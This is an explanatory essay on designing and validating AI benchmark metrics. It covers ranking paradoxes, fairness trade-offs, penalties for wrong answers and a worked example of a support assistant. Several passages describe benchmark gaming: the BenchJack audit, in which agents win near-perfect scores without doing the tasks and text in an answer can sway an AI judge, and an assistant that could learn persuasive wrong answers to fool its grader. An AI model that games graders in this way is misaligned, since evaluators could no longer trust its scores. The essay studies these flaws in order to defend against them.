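- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two.

Ranking models by their average place breaks the last condition, as the example of model C showed. Using a majority vote to decide which model in each pair ranks higher meets it, but can break the second condition. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from results for MMLU, a benchmark with 57 academic subjects. It treats metrics rather than tasks as the voters, and compares three models on formal logic by accuracy, response time and length of output.

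| Place | Accuracy | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32 seconds) | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) |
| Middle | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 seconds) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) |
| Worst | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49 seconds) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Because they searched many sets of three metrics, this shows that cycles are possible in most subjects, but not that a typical set of metrics produces one.

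They also ranked 15 models by average place and then added one more. In 44 subjects, adding a model could reverse the order of two existing ones. In world history, for instance, adding a Llama-2 model moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth place, behind GPT-3.5. The Llama-2 model was less accurate than all the others, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so of those two it lowered only Claude 3 Opus in the speed ranking.

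Arrow's theorem proves that any rule must fail for some set of rankings, but it doesn't show how often this happens or that more diverse benchmarks are less stable. Zhang and Hardt tested the link between diversity and stability empirically. They measured diversity by how much the models' order differs between tasks, and sensitivity by how much irrelevant changes affect the final ranking. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, they found that the more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive.

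Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averaged scores. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) explains that the theorem's conditions exclude information about the size of a difference, so a gap of 0.0001 counts the same as a gap of 1,000. Averaging uses this information, and adding model C can't change the order of A and B. But tasks with widely spread scores have more influence on the ranking, as in any weighted score.

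Gordienko and colleagues are more optimistic about rankings. They argue that Arrow's first condition is unreasonable for benchmarks, because metrics behave in systematic ways and many combinations of rankings never occur. Majority voting is safe, for example, if someone can arrange the models in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others progressively lower on either side of it. Economists call this pattern single-peaked preferences. If the line runs from small to large models, the smallest might rank first on speed, the largest on accuracy, and one in the middle on value for money.

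The researchers tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and in 1,426 of them (41%) the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. The conflict disappears in these cases, so a designer should check for this pattern before giving up on a single ranking. Adding a model or metric can destroy the pattern but never create it, so wider coverage still makes a stable ranking harder to achieve.

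A benchmark's organiser can also leave some pairs of models unranked, such as when each is better on a different metric. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* notes that benchmark designers usually aim for a complete ranking. A buyer who has to choose one model may need a complete ranking, but can produce it by deciding how much each metric matters.

### Correction and comparability

Correcting a mistake in a benchmark makes new scores more valid but harder to compare with old ones. METR corrected its time horizons in March 2026, and the values for recent models fell by up to 20%. Comparing a model's horizon from METR's January table with a newer model's corrected value would understate the progress between them.

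If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals about 0.32 doublings, or 1.3 months of progress. This error hardly matters for a trend over several years, but it could reverse the ranking of two models released in the same month.

Changing a benchmark's questions causes a bigger break in its record of scores. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, published a corrected version of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. The best score on that tier was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version.

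These two scores come from different tests, but the correction can't explain most of the difference. Even if 42% of the problems in the hardest tier were also faulty, and each fault had caused the best model of 2025 to lose a point it deserved, the model's true score would have been at most about 47%. Bounds like this are useful when nobody can rerun the old model.

A score can also change when the questions stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation. To play them, a model needs a harness, which is software that passes it information, carries out its moves and manages what it remembers. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, the foundation reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that uses memory features designed by OpenAI.

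Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models under the same conditions, and the foundation treats its result as the like-for-like figure. The other result is better evidence of what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's own tools. But anyone who compared an older model's standard score with Astra's 99.9% would wrongly credit the model with all of the improvement.

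Readers often lack the information to notice such differences. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt's wording or the limit on answer length. When both a developer and an outside organisation had reported a result, none of the developers' reports included all of these settings, compared with 16.6% of the outside organisations' reports.

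They also found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so most scores have no independent check. Of the groups of results that came from several organisations, 51.9% contained differences above the researchers' 5% threshold. These groups are a small and probably unusual part of the data, since organisations are more likely to repeat tests of famous models. Still, the figure is high enough that a reader shouldn't treat a difference of a few points between two companies' reports as evidence that one model is better.

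Reuel and colleagues propose recording in full how each score was produced. A report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH would also specify the source of the result, the version of the benchmark, the section and the scoring rule. These details prevent readers from mistaking two different tests for the same one, though they don't make the tests comparable.

Correction and comparability often conflict, but not always. If an organiser has kept every model's answers, it only has to regrade them to correct a grading error. If the questions or the harness change, the organiser has to rerun the old models, and developers may have withdrawn some of them. Running a few models on both versions helps to estimate how much scores changed, but the change may differ between models, as it did when METR's fix changed models' horizons by different percentages. An organiser should therefore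 correct serious errors, label each version clearly, and mark a visible break on any chart that combines scores from different versions.

### Realism, cost and reliability

A week-long programming project is more like real work than a ten-minute puzzle, but it costs more to create, run and grade. Only a few of the longest tasks behind METR's time horizons have measured human times, so METR has to use estimates for the rest. It considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have already reached that range.

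The conflict is partly arithmetic. Suppose an evaluator can pay for 800 hours of expert time and has one expert complete each task. The 95% margin of error for a model that passes half of n tasks is 1.96 × √(0.25/n).

| Length of each task | Number of tasks | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 800 | ±3.5 points |
| 8 hours | 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 40 hours | 20 | ±21.9 points |

With 20 tasks, the evaluator could barely tell a model that succeeds 40% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time. The measured human times would also be rough, because one expert might take twice as long as another. Having three experts do each 40-hour task would make these times more reliable, but the budget would then cover only six tasks.

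Grading by partial credit extracts more information from each task. But the steps of a project depend on one another, so 20 checkpoints in one project provide much less information than 20 separate tasks. As with graders that share their errors, if the correlation between any two checkpoints were 0.5, all 20 would provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

Realistic grading can also be less reliable. An automated test gives the same result each time, but it can pass code that a project's maintainers would reject. Maintainers judge code more realistically, but those in METR's study of SWE-bench often rejected changes that had already been accepted into their own projects.

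Drawing on their experience in industry, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Matters in a Measure?* that researchers commonly judge a search metric by its sensitivity and validity. Companies, they add, also have to consider its cost, how much it depends on which searches they sample, whether they can trace the cause of a strange result, and what the metric encourages people to do.

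If longer tasks cost more to run, using them on a fixed budget means running fewer tasks, which makes the results less precise. A larger budget can buy both realism and reliability. A cheaper option is to use many short tasks to compare models precisely, and a few long ones to check whether the short tasks still predict performance on real work. If the two sets of results start to diverge, that is a good reason to pay for more long tasks.

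### Two definitions of fairness

Most conflicts over fairness seem to call for a better model or better data. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova showed that some would remain even then. Suppose a support assistant flags refund claims that it suspects are fraudulent, and the company wants it to treat customers in two regions equally. Equal treatment could mean at least three things:

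- Precision, the share of flagged claims that really are fraudulent, is the same in both regions.
- The miss rate, the share of fraudulent claims that the assistant fails to flag, is the same.
- The false-positive rate, the share of honest claims that it flags, is the same.

Let p be the prevalence, meaning the share of claims that are fraudulent, and suppose there are N claims. The assistant correctly flags this many fraudulent ones:

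true positives = pN × (1 − miss rate)

Precision is the number of true positives divided by all flagged claims, so the number of honest claims it flags must be:

false positives = true positives × (1 − precision) / precision

There are (1 − p)N honest claims in total. Dividing by this number gives Chouldechova's relation:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

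If precision and the miss rate are the same in both regions, only the prevalence, p, can differ on the right side of the equation, so the false-positive rates must differ whenever the prevalences do. The table gives an example with 1,000 claims in each region, a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of fraud | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 200 |
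| Fraudulent claims flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Honest claims flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Honest claims in total | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

An honest customer in region 1 is four times as likely to face a false accusation. The company could lower the false-positive rate in region 1 to 0.05, but then either precision or the miss rate would no longer be equal across regions. If precision stays at 0.8, the assistant has to miss 80% of the fraud in region 1. If the miss rate stays at 0.2, precision in region 1 has to rise to about 0.94.

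This conflict is proven, because the relation follows from the definitions. It disappears if the prevalences are equal or if the assistant never flags an honest claim, and it is small when the prevalences are close. With prevalences of 0.50 and 0.48, the false-positive rates would be 0.20 and about 0.18.

The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* (2016) that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the tool had rated about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of White defendants as higher risk. The tool's developer replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were largely correct. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so an imperfect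 tool that was equally precise for both groups and missed the same share of reoffenders in each would have had unequal false-positive rates.

The proof doesn't show that the tool was fair. "Reoffending" in such data means that the police or courts recorded a new offence, so heavier policing of one group would make that group's reoffending rate look higher. Nor does the proof show which kind of error matters most. For refund claims, a company might reasonably decide that a false accusation is worse than a missed fraud, and equalise the false-positive rates. It should make that decision openly, because choosing a metric without discussing fairness still favours one definition of fairness over the others.

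### How the remedies affect the desired properties

Manheim includes a table of how each way of improving a metric is likely to affect six desired properties: availability, cost, immediacy, simplicity, fairness and non-corruptibility. The entries are his judgements, not measurements. For example, he expects monitoring people's behaviour for signs of gaming to have negative effects on the first three, a mixed effect on simplicity, and positive effects on fairness and non-corruptibility. The table has no column for validity, so a remedy could improve all six properties and still leave the metric measuring the wrong thing.

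The table below summarises the benefits and drawbacks that he describes for the main remedies, alongside evidence from AI.

| Remedy | Likely benefits (Manheim) | Likely drawbacks (Manheim) | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several separate metrics | Harder to game, fewer neglected goals | Less simple, and people may not know what to focus on | Helps less when the metrics share a flaw, as reward models often do |
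| One combined score | Easier comparison, harder to game | Complex, sometimes incoherent | Averaging several graders can still reward their shared errors |
| Secret metric | Harder to game | Less fair and transparent, and secrecy fades with use | Little protection if the metric is a training reward |
| Choosing the metric afterwards | Measures stay easy to understand, gaming can be ignored | Late feedback, room for unfair decisions | Unsuitable for rewards that training needs at every attempt |
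| Randomisation | Gaming pays less | Less simple, may seem unfair | Random weights give a model that maximises its average reward no reason to balance tasks |
| Human judgement | Captures what counts miss, fast feedback | Expensive, may seem unfair | Users' ratings can reward flattery |
| Limiting optimisation | Less pressure to game | Limits become targets, complacency | Quality often peaks and then falls, which supports a limit |
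| Monitoring for gaming | Fairer, harder to corrupt | Costs money, needs extra data | Works best if training never uses the monitoring signal |
| No metric | No number to game | Harder to manage | Imitating people beat maximising a flawed metric in two of three simple games |

The evidence contradicts Manheim most on secrecy and randomisation. He writes mainly about people, who can be deterred by uncertainty and who work less willingly under rules that seem unfair. Neither is usually true of a model in training, so these two remedies are more useful for influencing the companies that develop AI than for training the models.

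Which drawbacks are acceptable also depends on who uses the metric. Manheim argues that public authorities have a greater duty to be fair and to prevent corruption, while private businesses more often need fast feedback. He adds that a metric may need more protection against gaming when the rewards are high or when people must take part. A court that uses a risk score therefore has more reason to accept a slow, expensive metric than a company has when choosing between two versions of a support assistant.

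## A process for designing a metric, with a worked example

Most ways of improving a metric solve one problem and create another, so a designer has to work out which problems matter before choosing how to improve the metric. Manheim sets out six steps for doing this, as an outline to adapt.

Suppose the support company wants an assistant that answers factual questions about its products, such as whether a spare part fits a certain boiler. When the assistant doesn't know, it should say so, and a member of staff will answer instead.

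| Step | What the designer asks | The company's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand the system | What does it include, what causes what, and who is affected? | Customers, the supplier, and staff who take over unanswered questions |
| 2. Identify the goals | What should happen now, and in the longer term? | Correct answers, and few customers who buy the wrong part |
| 3. Choose the desiderata | Which properties matter most here? | Fast enough for training, hard to game, easy to explain |
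| 4. List candidate measures | What can someone measure, and what would it miss? | Accuracy, a score with penalties, user ratings, returned parts |
| 5. Plan use and likely failures | Will the metric diagnose or reward, and how could it go wrong? | It will train the assistant, so staff try to cheat it first |
| 6. Schedule review | On what date, and what would justify an earlier one? | Every three months, or when a trigger occurs |

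### Describing the system and the goal

For the company, the first step is to trace what happens after each kind of reply. A correct answer saves a member of staff a few minutes. A wrong answer leads the customer to order a part that doesn't fit, send it back and call again. "I don't know" passes the question to staff, who would have had to answer it if there were no assistant.

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke et al., 2024), a framework for biomedical image analysis, bases the choice of metric on a description of this kind. Users fill in a "problem fingerprint", a structured list of the features of a task that affect which metrics suit it. One feature is the size of the objects in the image. A common score for outlining a tumour is twice the overlap between the computer's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. Missing one pixel lowers a perfect score of 1 to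 0.999 for a 400-pixel tumour, but to 0.86 for a four-pixel one. A researcher who has described the tumours first will know not to rely on this score for tiny ones. The fingerprint also covers whether some mistakes are worse than others, which is the main issue for the company's assistant.

*Litmus* (Gupta, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a program from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that reads an AI system's source code, asks its users questions and proposes metrics for each part of the system. For example, it asks whether an abstention, such as the reply "insufficient evidence", counts as a success or a failure. The answer isn't in the code, and it determines whether the company should worry when abstentions rise or when they fall.

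The company decides that an abstention is better than a wrong answer and worse than a right one. It estimates that a right answer saves $4 compared with passing the question to staff, and a wrong one costs $12. With these rough figures, the company can express its vague goal of an assistant that is "honest about its limits" in a formula.

### Choosing among candidate measures

The company wants to train the assistant on its metric, so it needs a score for every answer, without a long delay, and the metric must be hard to game. Manheim cites advice from the research organisation IDinsight on development impact bonds, in which payments depend on a programme's measured results. One requirement is that the outcomes "hold up under pressure". The metric should also be simple, because the supplier has to understand what the company is paying for.

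| Candidate | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly | How much the assistant gets right | The harm from wrong answers |
| Share of the given answers that are right | Whether customers can rely on an answer | An assistant could answer one easy question and score 100% |
| Right answers minus a penalty for wrong ones | Both benefits and harm | Differences in harm between questions |
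| Customers' ratings | Tone and clarity | Errors that customers haven't discovered yet |
| Parts that customers return because they don't fit | Actual harm | Anything that happened in the last few weeks |

The RAND report on automated vehicles separates leading measures from lagging ones. Leading measures arrive early but often have no clear causal link to the goal, while lagging measures are more closely connected to it but may come too late. Returned parts are a lagging measure, so the company can't train on them, but they are a good check on whatever it does train on. The company decides to use the score with a penalty to train and compare versions, and to use returned parts for monitoring.

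### How large the penalty should be

Accuracy gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If the assistant's chance of being right is p, a guess earns p points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing doesn't lower its expected score, however small p is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and argue that benchmarks scored this way encourage models to state falsehoods confidently instead of admitting uncertainty.

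Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses λ points, answering earns this much on average:

p − λ(1 − p)

This is above zero when p > λ/(1 + λ). Suppose the designer wants an answer only when the chance of being right exceeds a threshold t. Setting λ/(1 + λ) equal to t gives λ = t + tλ, so λ(1 − t) = t, and:

λ = t/(1 − t)

The table shows the penalty for several thresholds, and what the assistant would earn on average by answering.

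| Threshold t | Penalty | Average score if p = 0.6 | Average score if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy alone) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The company's costs determine its threshold. Answering breaks even when 4p = 12(1 − p), so the threshold is p = 0.75. The penalty is the cost of a wrong answer divided by the saving from a right one, which is 12/4 = 3.

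Suppose the company tests two versions of the assistant on 1,000 questions.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score per question | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 0 | 70% | −0.20 | −$800 |
| B | 620 | 60 | 320 | 62% | 0.44 | $1,760 |

Accuracy would favour A, which loses money, while the new score favours B.

The score can work as a training reward even if the assistant never calculates a probability. Suppose 90% of its answers about pumps are right, but only 40% of its answers about discontinued valves are. Answering earns an average of 0.6 points for pumps and −1.4 for valves, so training reinforces answering about pumps and abstaining about valves. Training can do this only to the extent that the model distinguishes the two kinds of question.

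Kalai and colleagues would also state the threshold in the instructions for each question. Otherwise, a model that often declines to answer and one that rarely does might score differently only because their developers assumed different penalties.

A single penalty doesn't suit every question. If a wrong answer about gas safety cost $396, the threshold would be 0.99 and the penalty 99, so one mistake would cancel 99 right answers. High penalties also make a score noisy, because it depends on a few errors. With version B's results, the 95% margin of error on 1,000 questions is about 0.06 points for a penalty of 3 and about 0.15 for a penalty of 9. The company would do better to send all safety questions to staff and leave them out of the score.

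### Proper scoring rules

The penalty is closely related to the proper scoring rules that statisticians use to judge forecasts. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950.

Suppose the assistant attaches to each answer a probability q that the answer is right. One version of the Brier score gives 1 − (1 − q)² points for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the average is:

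p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The average score is highest when q = p, and overstating or understating the probability by 0.2 lowers the average by 0.04 points. The average also rises with p, so the score rewards knowledge as well as honest reporting of the probability.

The Brier score is in effect an average of the penalty scores for every possible threshold. To see this, multiply the points at each threshold by 2(1 − t), so that a right answer earns 2(1 − t) and a wrong one loses 2t. This changes the scale but not the break-even point. If the assistant answers whenever q is above t, adding up the points over all thresholds from 0 to q gives:

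right answer: ∫ 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −∫ 2t dt = −q²

These are the Brier points. The company's score depends only on whether the assistant is on the correct side of 0.75, so a 76% chance of being right counts the same as 99%. That is enough for a company that only has to decide whether to show an answer or call a member of staff, and the score is easier to explain to a supplier. A developer whose customers face many different costs has more reason to use the Brier score.

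### Checking what a reward implies

Before training a system on a score, a designer can calculate what behaviour the score would favour. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions, the rules that assign rewards in reinforcement learning. The paper applies the checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and finds flaws in nearly all.

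One check is whether the reward ranks outcomes as people would, with a successful trip earning more than staying parked, and staying parked earning more than crashing. Another is how likely a crash can be before staying parked scores better than driving. Suppose a successful trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 90. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds, driving scores better on average whenever 10p > 90(1 − p), or p > 0.9. So despite the large crash penalty, a car trained on this reward would score better by driving than by staying parked even if it crashed on almost one trip in ten.

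The company's score ranks right answers, abstentions and wrong answers in the intended order. The risk check is the same calculation that produced the threshold. With that threshold, the company accepts up to one wrong answer in four on the hardest questions the assistant answers. If the managers are unhappy with that figure, they have probably underestimated how bad a wrong answer is.

### Pre-gaming

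Other flaws appear only when someone tries to exploit the metric. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", or looking for ways to cheat a metric before releasing it. He relates it to the pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and works out why. He warns that teams often run these exercises badly.

Closing a loophole can do harm by dictating how people work. Manheim gives the example of a school that measures the hours teachers spend in class, which discourages them from planning lessons or consulting colleagues. The school could require a set number of hours for each of these activities, but teachers would then lose the freedom to choose whichever helps their pupils most.

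In May 2026, Wang and colleagues released BenchJack, a program that automates pre-gaming for benchmarks that test AI agents. It directs a coding agent to map how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, search for flaws, and then try to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The last step matters because a score is much easier to verify than a list of suspected flaws. The agent has to run the benchmark the official way and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

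Wang and colleagues derived eight classes of flaw from earlier incidents:

- The agent and the grader share an environment.
- The agent can reach the answers.
- The grader runs material that the agent submitted.
- Text in an answer can influence an AI judge's verdict.
- The grader matches text too loosely.
- The scoring logic has gaps.
- The grader trusts results that the agent could have altered.
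- The agent has more permissions than the task requires.

The audit found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, including tests of programming, web browsing and computer use. Some of these flaws allowed the near-perfect scores mentioned earlier, on nine of the ten benchmarks. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is. Poor separation between agent and grader was less common than some other flaws, but it often made the whole benchmark vulnerable.

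Repairing the flaws was harder than finding them. A second coding agent patched each benchmark, which stopped nearly all the original attacks. But when BenchJack audited the patched versions, the share of tasks it could cheat on had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues then repeated the attacks and repairs on those four. After three rounds, the share was below 10% on all four and zero on two of them.

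A plausible explanation is that the four benchmarks had sounder designs from the start, with features such as strong isolation between agent and grader, while each patch to the others left the basic weakness in place. But Wang and colleagues chose the four because the first repair had worked on them, and they report no repeated repairs on the other six. A result of zero also means only that BenchJack found no further way to cheat, and a more capable attacker might find one.

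A benchmark that resists cheating can still be invalid. OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, one of the four, to be broken. Pre-gaming tests whether someone can get a high score dishonestly, but designers also need to check that an honest solution scores well.

### Trying to game the assistant's score

The company gives three members of staff an afternoon to find ways to raise the assistant's score without making it more useful. They first propose an assistant that always says "I don't know". It would score 0 and beat version A, but this isn't gaming, because the company estimates that sending every question to staff is cheaper than using A. The estimates assume that staff have time for the extra questions, so the company needs to watch their workload.

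Their next idea is a vague answer, such as "this part fits most recent boilers", which a lenient grader might pass. The company decides to count a response as an answer only if it commits to something the customer could act on, and to treat anything vaguer as an abstention. Reuel and colleagues include this kind of decision in a checklist for evaluations, where they ask how the evaluator will classify refusals, partial answers and malformed outputs.

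They also find that the assistant could offset mistakes by adding true but trivial statements. If the grader scores each statement separately, three obvious facts (+3) cancel the penalty for one wrong answer (−3). Grading each reply as a whole, and failing it if the main answer is wrong, removes this incentive.

The most serious weakness is the grader, a language model that compares each reply with an answer written by an expert. If it passes a share a of wrong answers by mistake, a wrong answer earns this much on average:

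a − 3(1 − a) = 4a − 3

| Wrong answers that the grader passes | Average points for a wrong answer | Chance of being right above which answering pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3.0 | 75% |
| 10% | −2.6 | 72% |
| 25% | −2.0 | 67% |
| 50% | −1.0 | 50% |
| 75% | 0 | Any chance above zero |

An assistant that learned to write persuasive mistakes could therefore weaken the penalty without anyone changing the formula. A grader that is too strict causes the opposite problem. If it rejects a share b of right answers, a right answer earns 1 − 4b points on average. When b is 25%, the average is zero, so even an assistant that is always right gains nothing by answering.

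To measure both kinds of error, the company has experts grade 200 replies from each new version, and it doesn't use these grades for training. It can use the same sample to check whether the assistant abstains more often with some groups of customers, such as those who write in a second language.

### When to revise or retire the metric

Manheim recommends setting a date for routine review and deciding in advance what else should trigger one, because even a good metric tends to go wrong as people and systems change. One of his examples is a sales target that encourages pushy selling. The sales figure looks good while repeat sales or customer satisfaction fall, so monitoring those two measures can reveal the problem early.

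Research on AI evaluation covers this step less than most others. For their work on Evaluation Cards, a format for reporting AI test results, Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 studies, extracted 730 recommendations, and assigned each to one or more stages of an evaluation. Of these recommendations, 44% concerned reporting and transparency, 6% robustness (including gaming), and 5% monitoring after release. These percentages don't measure how well companies monitor their metrics.

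The Evaluation Cards database also has a field for whether a benchmark or model is maintained, deprecated or replaced, but it was blank for all 635 benchmarks. The field is voluntary and the database is new, so this is weak evidence of neglect, but readers can't use the database to find out whether a benchmark is out of date.

The company adopts these triggers, which it can change at each routine review:

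| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The grader passes more than 10% of wrong answers, or rejects more than 5% of right ones | Repair the grader before training continues |
| The score rises for two months but returned parts per 1,000 answers don't fall | Stop training on the score and read a sample of conversations |
| The estimated cost of a wrong answer changes by more than a quarter | Recalculate the threshold and penalty |
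| Test questions appear in public or in training data | Replace the questions |
| Experts find faults in more than half of the questions that the best version gets wrong | Audit the whole test |
| The best versions differ by less than the margin of error in two successive rounds | Write harder questions, or retire the test |

For example, if the cost of a wrong answer rose from $12 to $36, the threshold would become 36/40, or 0.9, and the penalty would rise from 3 to 9.

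The last two triggers apply when a test no longer distinguishes good versions from better ones. By the time OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, scores had climbed close to the highest that an honest model could reach. The checklist from Reuel and colleagues includes specifying beforehand when a test will count as saturated. A rule set in advance is harder to ignore when the scores are flattering. Someone who doesn't benefit from high scores should still make the decision, since a supplier with a good score has no reason to want a new test.

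### Is the process worth the effort?

The process is largely unproven. Manheim supports his steps with arguments and examples, not with a trial comparing designers who followed them with designers who didn't. A sceptic could also object that the process is slow.

The review of 52 studies can't fill this gap. Reuel and colleagues found agreement that validity and transparency matter, but also unresolved trade-offs between standard methods and methods that suit a particular purpose, and between thorough procedures and manageable ones. The sceptic's complaint about slowness is therefore one side of an unsettled dispute. Agreement among researchers also doesn't show that their advice improves metrics. Nor is the review independent support for Manheim, who co-wrote it and whose 2023 paper is one of the 52 studies.

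Gupta and colleagues came closest to testing the whole approach. Their program establishes a system's purpose before it proposes any metric, much as Manheim's first two steps do. They compared the program's metrics with those from four automated alternatives on three AI systems, measuring how closely each set of scores tracked separate judgements of quality.

| AI system | Correlation for Litmus | Correlation for the best alternative |
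|---|---|---|
| Sorting financial accounts | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Answering scientific questions | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Assessing audit risk | 0.39 | 0.36 |

Litmus came first each time. Gupta and colleagues call its lead on scientific questions decisive, but that test had only 58 examples, and the 95% intervals overlap (0.43 to 0.93 for Litmus and 0.24 to 0.63 for the best alternative). On the other two systems, a language model supplied the quality judgements. The researchers were also testing their own product, and they acknowledge that its use in client projects doesn't establish that it improves on metrics designed by hand. The results are encouraging about asking questions first, but they come from an automated tool, so they are weak evidence of how well six steps would work for a committee.

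Individual steps have better support. BenchJack's results show that looking for ways to cheat before release finds serious flaws in widely used benchmarks, and that these flaws can be fixed. Arithmetic is enough, without a trial, to show that the penalty for wrong answers changes which answers raise the expected score. However, the penalty is based on estimates of how harmful wrong answers are, and those estimates could be wrong.

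Whether this process is too slow depends on what designers would do otherwise. Gupta and colleagues cite a survey of 110 papers on text-generating systems, in which 76.9% of the reported uses of metrics came with no reason for the choice. Even an hour spent writing down the goal, the harm from each kind of error and the easiest way to game the metric would be an improvement.

The company can estimate whether the full process would pay for itself. Choosing version A instead of B costs it $2,560 per 1,000 questions. If the company receives 1,000 questions a week and the full process takes $10,000 of staff time, avoiding that mistake would cover the cost in about four weeks. If it receives 1,000 questions a year, that would take almost four years, and the company should use the one-hour version of the process instead. Both estimates assume that the company would otherwise have relied on accuracy,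 and that the process leads it to the better version.
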